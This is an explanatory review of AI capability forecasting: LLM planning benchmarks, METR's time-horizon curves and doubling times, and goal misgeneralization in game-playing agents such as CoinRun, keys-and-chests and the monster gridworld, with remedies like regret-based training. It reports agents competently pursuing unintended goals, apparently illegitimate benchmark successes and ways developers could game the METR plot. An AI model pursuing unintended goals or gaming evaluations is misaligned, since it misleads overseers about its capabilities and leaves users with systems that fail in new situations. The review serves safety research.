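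In an updated version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal tested still newer models, collecting plans between June and September 2026. They found no clear evidence that language models keep track of the state while they plan. On average, only 3.55 actions per plan were executable, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions.

Those averages combine frontier models with small open ones, and formal prompts with three kinds of plain-language prompt. With formal prompts alone, the success rates of three of the frontier models were:

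| Problem set | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 blocks | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| Blocksworld, more blocks | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| Elevator | 65% | 100% | 10% |
| Logistics | 50% | 100% | 7% |
| Satellite | 81% | 99% | 0% |

GPT-6 Sol scored at least 96% on both Blocksworld sets, Elevator and Satellite.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28% on the easiest set but 100% on a harder version of the same puzzle. Other measures from Armony and colleagues suggest a reason. Nearly all the actions in its three-block plans were correct and in the right position, but the average plan needed two or three changes to match a correct one. The plans must usually have been missing their final actions, which looks more like a problem with how the model ended its answers, or how the software read them, than a failure to plan the moves for three blocks.

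Some of the plain-language results also look like artefacts. On the larger Blocksworld set, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 0% with the one-example prompt, and their results on every other measure matched to two decimal places. Three different models are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way by chance. The same models scored between 90% and 100% on that set when the prompt was formal or asked them to track the state.

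Armony and colleagues also excluded about a third of the expected plans, because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or gave an answer the software couldn't interpret. The success rates therefore cover only the remaining plans.

Even with these allowances, some of the unevenness between domains is probably real. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% or more of the formal Blocksworld problems but half of the formal Logistics ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all the Spanner tasks in the competition set but about a third of the Rovers tasks. So a good score in one domain is a weak basis for predicting the score in another.

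### What counts as extrapolation for a frontier model

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which Tower of Hanoi puzzles are out-of-distribution for GPT-5, because its training data is unpublished. The data might include full solutions for 10 disks, or none for more than 5. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point, and add that computational complexity alone is not enough to tell which problems are hard for a language model.

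A model is unlikely to have seen the answers to newly generated tasks, but the competition domains have been public for years, and it may have practised on other tasks of the same kind and size. Planning problems are also convenient for reinforcement learning, because developers can generate any number of them and check the answers automatically. Outsiders do not know whether any developer trained these models on such problems.

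Scrambled names are the best available substitute, since no training set can have contained those random strings. A model that still plans well with them can apply its skill to new names. This does not show that it can solve larger tasks, because the scrambled tasks are the same size as the originals.

Each model in the GPT series was trained differently, almost certainly on more and better data, so the rise from 0 to 20 to 205 tasks shows how quickly developers raised the limit, not how far any one model's planning reaches beyond its training. Developers may have taught the models a more general method or covered more problems in training. The difference can matter a great deal when deciding what to trust a model with, because only a general method will help with a kind of problem the developers didn't think of.

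### Where the 2025 prediction failed

Most of what Shojaee and colleagues measured has held up. The models of early 2025 began making mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks, though the solutions fit well within their output limits. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found the same threshold with a different model and a different way of prompting. They also saw effort fall on puzzles the model could not solve. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs were wrong, and the revised paper no longer includes them.

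Treating a limit of particular models as a likely limit of the approach was a mistake. By August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, models of the same general kind were solving planning tasks with hundreds of steps. None of these later studies repeated the original test disk by disk with the newest models. Each of those models surely still fails at some number of disks, but a collapse point that moves with every generation is not a fundamental barrier.

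Lawsen correctly argued that the evidence did not support a fundamental limit, but wrongly attributed the Tower of Hanoi failures to the length of the answer. The models were unreliable at following a long procedure, and the next generation was more reliable.

The Tower of Hanoi arithmetic would have supported a more useful forecast in 2025. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model must roughly halve its error rate per move to keep the same success rate. To solve 10 disks half the time, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to cut its error rate from about 0.67% per move to 0.07%, a tenfold improvement. Anyone could have set that target then and checked each new model against it. The collapse curve doesn't show how soon a model would meet the target, because that depends on how fast error rates fall between model generations.

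## Language-model agents on long tasks

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, most tasks people want language models to do, such as fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program, have no known number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It tests agents, which are language models running in software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

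### How METR fits the horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR determines how long each task takes a human. About four professionals typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

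Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. An agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed on about 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

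A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

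Forecasts based on these data can describe how a single model's success falls as tasks get longer or how quickly the horizon grows from one model to the next, and people often confuse the two.

### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. This would explain how an agent could manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just two shorter ones in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of completing the eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing the 16-hour one.

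This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. The task length at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p) / ln(0.5). If the 50% horizon is four hours, the task length is 240 × 0.322, or about 77 minutes, at 80% success, and 240 × 0.0145, or about 3.5 minutes, at 99%.

The proposal fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which under the proposal implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

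Human performance did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate implies about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, apparently by halving success each time the length doubles.)

Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with task length:

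p = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

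Later figures show the same pattern. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. Given the 12-hour figure, a constant failure rate would give 3.9 hours at 80%, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would give 1.8.

The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks, as this comparison for a four-hour horizon shows:

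| Curve | Length at 99% success | Length at 80% success | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.5 minutes | 77 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 48 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 12 seconds | 36 minutes | 20% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's curve fit about equally well, with each doing better on seven models. At 99% success, their horizons differ about sixfold in the table, while Ord puts the difference at twentyfold. METR does not report 99% horizons because that would take many more very short tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. When 99% reliability is needed, it is therefore better to test the agent on tasks of the required length than to extrapolate from its 50% horizon.

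The data include how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded, but not when in a run the agent went wrong. The falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that agents get better as a task goes on, though Hamilton also took it as a sign that they do. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord had pointed out in 2025.

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate during every task, but its 50% horizon is 16 hours for half of the tasks and one hour for the other half. Its overall success rate would be 45% at four hours and 25% at 16 hours. A single constant failure rate that gives 45% success at four hours would give only 4% at 16. By 16 hours, almost all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the overall failure rate seems to fall even though the agent never gets more reliable. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves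 suggests that METR's suite contains such a mixture.

### Following a plan without mistakes

To see how errors develop during a run, researchers need a task whose steps are all alike. In their running-sum experiments, Sinha and colleagues gave the model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total.

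All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Anyone who measured 99.5% accuracy on the first turn and assumed it would stay constant would have predicted that this drop would take about 138 turns.

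Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step. Halving a small per-step error rate roughly doubles the number of turns a model can last. Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's time horizon could therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests seem to level off.

A model's accuracy declines during a run partly because its earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The growing length of the text also lowers accuracy by itself. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an entirely correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. They suggest that mistakes lead to more mistakes because a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more of them.

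Training models to reason removed the effect of earlier mistakes and greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

In the models without reasoning, the error rate rose during a run, whereas in METR's data the failure rate fell with task length. These results are compatible because the first was measured within a single run and the second across different tasks. Coding agents can also run their programs and see what went wrong, which the running-sum task did not allow.

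### Longer horizons from newer models

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) moved to the current suite in January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for the period since 2023.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
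| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months.

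The recent estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The best models were already solving most of the suite, which contained few tasks long enough for them to fail. Only 31 tasks took more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes their human times as estimates.

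Small choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

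A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI models can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

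In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Over a year, five hours grows to about 16 at the long-run doubling time of seven months, and to 40 at the recent doubling time of four months. The second figure is close to the work week reported in November, so extrapolating from the recent doubling time worked well, but the data available in January did not clearly favour either doubling time.

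### Acceleration at Anthropic

The doubling time may be changing again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about the company's training runs, unreleased models and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

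The public case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks, so "twice as fast" does not translate directly into a time horizon. If it meant that the horizon doubled every two months instead of every four, the horizon would grow 64-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

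Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. METR also stresses that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even so, the assessment is a good reason not to treat any past doubling time as fixed.

### Why the trend does not measure extrapolation

The models on METR's chart differ in their training, as the GPT models on the planning-competition tasks did. Suppose one model trains on tasks of up to an hour and can do two-hour tasks, and its successor trains on tasks of up to eight hours and can do 16-hour tasks. The horizon has grown eightfold, but each model can only do tasks twice as long as the longest it trained on. If the successor had trained on 20-hour tasks, its 16-hour horizon would require no extrapolation in length.

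Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, but there are reasons to think training explains much of the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, links the faster growth to increased spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once this spending is a large share of total computing costs. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many test tasks have public descriptions, and that a developer could raise its score by training on cybersecurity contests, which made up most of the tasks in one range of task lengths.

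The single-model curve has the same problem, because outsiders don't know how long the model's longest training tasks were. To measure extrapolation, researchers would need to know that length and test the model on longer tasks of the same kind.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

The most common complaint is about how people read the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that an agent can do a professional's daily work. METR's human times come from contractors who are new to each task, so the times probably overstate how long someone familiar with the work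 would need.

ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only people's successful attempts at a task, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

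The size of that gap is doubtful. The longer horizons are conversions from a general capability index, not METR's own measurements, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. But METR agrees about the direction of the gap. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

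METR also accepts that horizons differ between fields, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but excluded benchmarks where the time humans need for a task predicted model success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful.

The November update includes tests of some work that automatic scoring leaves out. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because there is no quick way to check whether an answer is good. A model that can finish a week-long programming task may therefore fail at a much shorter task that depends on judgement, and its time horizon on software does not predict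 this.

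## Game-playing agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

All failures count the same towards a time horizon, whether the agent lacked the skill for a task or skilfully did something else. Researchers can tell these apart in video games by moving whatever earns the reward and leaving the obstacles as they were. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it still gets past the obstacles but heads for the wrong place.

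### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

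The agents still ran and jumped to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Some coins lie directly in the agent's path, so even an agent that couldn't see coins would hit a few. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their agents missed it somewhat less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score, so the agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

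Agents missed the coin far less often in the test when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and larger shares reduced the misses further. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stalls separately, as failures of skill, but they did this on levels like those in training. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and their agents then found coins anywhere.

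The original agents might have been heading for the wall beside the coin rather than the end of the level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Like the Sokoban network, the agent has a separate output, called the critic, that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so anyone using it to identify the agent's goal would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

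### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, training never penalized the agent for running to the right. A second game shows that an agent can also learn a goal that is merely useful for earning reward in training. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth collecting, and tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Usually this only wasted time and so did little harm, like the Sokoban network's preference for the first route to connect. Occasionally, however, the agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner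 of the screen.

### Monster gridworld

Shah and colleagues built a game in which test episodes differ from training episodes only in length. The agent moves around a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and none for shields. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point if it collides with one without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while any monsters remain, then on apples.

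The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They trained ten agents for each length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran each of the others for 100 episodes.

| Training episodes | Test length relative to training | Monster-free periods in training | Behaviour once the monsters are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 8 times | almost none | keeps seeking shields, at the expense of apples |
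| 100 steps | 2 times | yes | almost identical to the 200-step agents |
| 200 steps | the same | yes | picks up shields about as often as a random agent |

During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does as well in training as one that prefers them only when there are monsters. The reward was correct throughout, and the 25-step agents earned points for eating some apples, but this wasn't enough to teach them when to stop collecting shields.

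Episode length alone is a misleading measure of how far these agents are from their training. The 100-step agents ran for twice as long as in training and showed no sign of trouble, because their training already included steps with no monsters left. A forecaster who measured only episode length might look for a ratio between two and eight at which the learned goal fails. It would be more useful to ask when the last monster usually disappears and whether training episodes continue past that point.

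The agent also creates the new situation by playing well. A weaker agent that never destroyed all the monsters would not reach the part of the episode where its preference for shields does harm. Testing a weak version of an agent may therefore not reveal the harm a stronger version would do.

The 25-step agents pursued the wrong goal only partly. After the monsters had gone, they collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but they still differed clearly from the 200-step agents.

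### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the test. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. The other is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule d that turns what it observes into a move. Each explanation gets a total probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · w(R), summed over all goals R

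p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · w(d), summed over all rules d

Here w is the weight the researcher gives each goal or rule in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The agent then looks goal-directed but isn't achieving the intended goal.

They tried this on four kinds of path through a 20×20 grid. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

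| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The method gives the right answer every time, but the researchers generated these paths with a script, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. The result also depends on which rules they include. Their devices could observe only the type of square directly ahead. For CoinRun, an obvious rule to include would be "always move right, and jump over anything in the way", which might explain the agent's path about as well as a goal does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026)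 notes that the definition also doesn't specify how low a "low" reward is.

Shah and colleagues use three more practical conditions for an example:

- The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, with no further training in between.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- There is some non-trivial task at which it does nearly as well as possible there.

Their formal definition also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to "want" anything.

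One of their examples meets the three conditions particularly well. An agent in a 3D world had to visit five coloured locations in an order it wasn't given, and in training it learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong location, the agent followed it anyway. It steered skilfully around obstacles but did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was getting. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, its skills failed and it got stuck near the top of the map, but it lost less reward than when it pursued the wrong goal.

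### When a wrong goal looks like a missing skill

CoinRun, the standard example, is a harder case because there are signs that the agent's network doesn't register the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two helper programs to decide when an expert should take over, using levels with randomly placed coins. The helper that received the raw picture called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The helper that received only the agent's internal activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. This second helper had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay, which suggests that the activations contained nothing useful about the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the helper could have failed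 to use information about the coin that the activations did contain.

If the agent can't detect coins, ignoring them looks like a failure of skill. It is still goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent acts in a goal-directed way and scores badly. By Shah and colleagues' definition, whether it counts depends on how quickly a trained agent could learn to fetch coins. Neither team's experiments show how quickly, because they included the moved coins from the start of training.

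Learning to notice a coin is probably easy for an agent that can already run, jump and dodge. Its failure to notice coins may also result from its goal, since an agent that only needs to reach the end gains nothing in training by tracking them. "Wrong goal" therefore still seems a fair description of CoinRun. It fits the maze networks less well, because they solve mazes by filling dead ends and would need a different method to handle loops.

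Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is more doubtful. An agent that never stopped learning earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it completely cleared most of its forests and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees. Shah and colleagues say it was pursuing the goal of chopping as fast as possible. But an agent whose goal was to get as much wood as possible over the long run would have made the same mistake if it hadn't yet learned how trees grow back.

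The agent's slow recovery seems to suggest that tuning could not fix the problem quickly, and so that this was not a goal failure. That isn't conclusive either, because trees almost never grew back in an empty forest, so the agent had very little to learn from. Missing knowledge explains the failure at least as well as a wrong goal does.

### The case that the evidence is weak

Hadshar (2023) concluded in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization was weak.

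One objection is that every example came from a demonstration, often with a crude difference between training and test, and that none had caused harm in the real world. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The partner-following agent, however, was not designed to fail. Another team had trained it for a different purpose, although it too ran in a simulation.

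Later experiments provide a better answer to the complaint about crude differences. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in the top-left corner. Even when 1% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. So agents can learn the wrong goal even when some of the training data distinguish it from the right one.

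Hadshar also objects that researchers observe only behaviour, so they can't show that a system has learned any goal. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, agreed in an interview for the review that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and that the system might just be following a wrong heuristic. The researchers could reply that this may not matter, because if a capable system reliably acts as though it had the wrong goal, its users face much the same problem whatever is happening inside it. That is a good reply about harm in a known situation. It is weaker for predicting what a system will do in new situations, where only a system with a real goal would find new ways to reach it.

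A wrong goal often shows up as poor performance, and developers wouldn't deploy a system that they saw performing poorly. Hadshar gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that learned to look for the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious lesions. It would fail when tested on more varied pictures, but this protects users only if the developers think to run that test. The CoinRun agent would have passed any test in which the coin lay at the end of the level.

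Hadshar was right that these games can't show how common or dangerous the problem will be in deployed systems. But they do show that an agent can be given correct rewards and behave competently in training, yet pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

### More varied training

Adding a few informative levels works, but the share needed varies a lot between games. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 10% in the cheese-in-the-corner game and in their version of keys and chests. About 1% was enough in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent might learn to look for the dish instead.

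Langosco and colleagues also tried varying the cheese's position within a region in one corner of the maze instead of always placing it in the same square. Agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but they kept relying on its location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a perfect guide.

### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare counterexamples can have so little effect. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and an agent that always runs to the corner gets 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, going to the wrong place lowers the agent's average reward by 0.01. Training always stops a little short of the best possible average, and if it stops within 0.02 of it, it can end with the corner-seeking agent.

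Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best reward achievable on the level − reward the agent achieved

A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 1 on any level where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary would choose only those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret close to the minimum, the agent will do nearly as well as possible in deployment, whatever mixture of those levels it meets.

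The proof assumes that the adversary can reach every kind of level that matters and that the rewards on those levels are correct. In practice, the method worked well but unevenly. When the cheese was out of place in 1% of mazes, all the regret-based versions learned to go to the cheese. The best version, which could edit levels and used the true best reward for each, did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative.

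Usually nobody knows the best achievable reward, so the program has to estimate it from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In keys and chests, this made the editing version do worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck when there are few chests, so the program underestimated regret on exactly the levels it needed. The method also can't help if none of the levels it can sample or create distinguish the two goals.

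### Asking a mentor

Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent ask for help during the test, without changing its training. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the move whenever the first asked. They compared several rules for when to ask, such as asking when the agent was unsure of its next move. Every rule improved the results on the 1,000 levels they used.

However, agents that asked an expert for help when unsure mostly did so at the far right wall, after they had passed the coin, and rarely when they reached a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked better because it brought in the expert before the agent had passed the coin. It worked about as well as using a program that detects unusual observations to decide when to ask.

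This is a serious problem for any method that relies on the agent to detect that something is wrong. An agent heading confidently for the end of the level has no reason to become less confident when it passes a coin. The helper that worked from the raw picture did much better than all of these rules, but it had trained on levels from the test, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

### Predicting the goal from training

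An observer of the original CoinRun training could not have told which goal the agent had, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals agree throughout training but conflict elsewhere, a training process may produce an agent with the wrong goal if it guarantees only that the agent is capable and does well in training.

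The observer could still have predicted that the goal was ambiguous by asking what always coincided with the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo do this for the cheese maze. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the training mazes didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. They used its preferences between pairs of the agent's attempts as a new reward. This helped for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region they tested, but not when the cheese was always in the same square.

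Reading an agent's decision rules can also reveal the problem, if the rules are simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose whole strategy is a short decision tree. The agent was trained in a game where the goal and the lava never moved, and the tree showed, before any test, that it hadn't learned to look for the goal.

A forecaster needs to know an agent's inductive biases to predict which of several possible goals it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. In the test, they presented each agent with pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

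The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. These scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This is some evidence that such agents don't merely behave erratically in new situations, though being drawn to certain shapes and colours would be enough to produce a consistent ranking.

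The researchers then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase. With their fitted numbers, an agent that started from zero and trained on red crosses would give about two thirds of the target value to the cross shape and one third to red. If it had trained on red diamonds first, it would already value red, and the cross shape would get only about a quarter. The real agents showed the same pattern, and also kept some of their preference for objects from the first stage of training.

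With 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, the model predicted the preferred object about 88% of the time, or 79% when the comparison left out how often the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on training histories that weren't used to fit it. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse. The goal of this kind of agent is therefore fairly predictable, provided the forecaster has already studied many similar agents.

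The results may not carry over even to a similar game. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line in a maze mostly followed colour. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

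## Language models: whether trained values extend as far as trained skills

The game-playing agents kept their skills on new levels but pursued the wrong goal. People who study AI risk disagree about whether advanced systems will do the same. They usually ask whether capabilities, meaning a model's skills, generalize further than alignment, meaning the match between what the model pursues and what its developers intended. For a language model, alignment includes honesty and respect for the limits people set.

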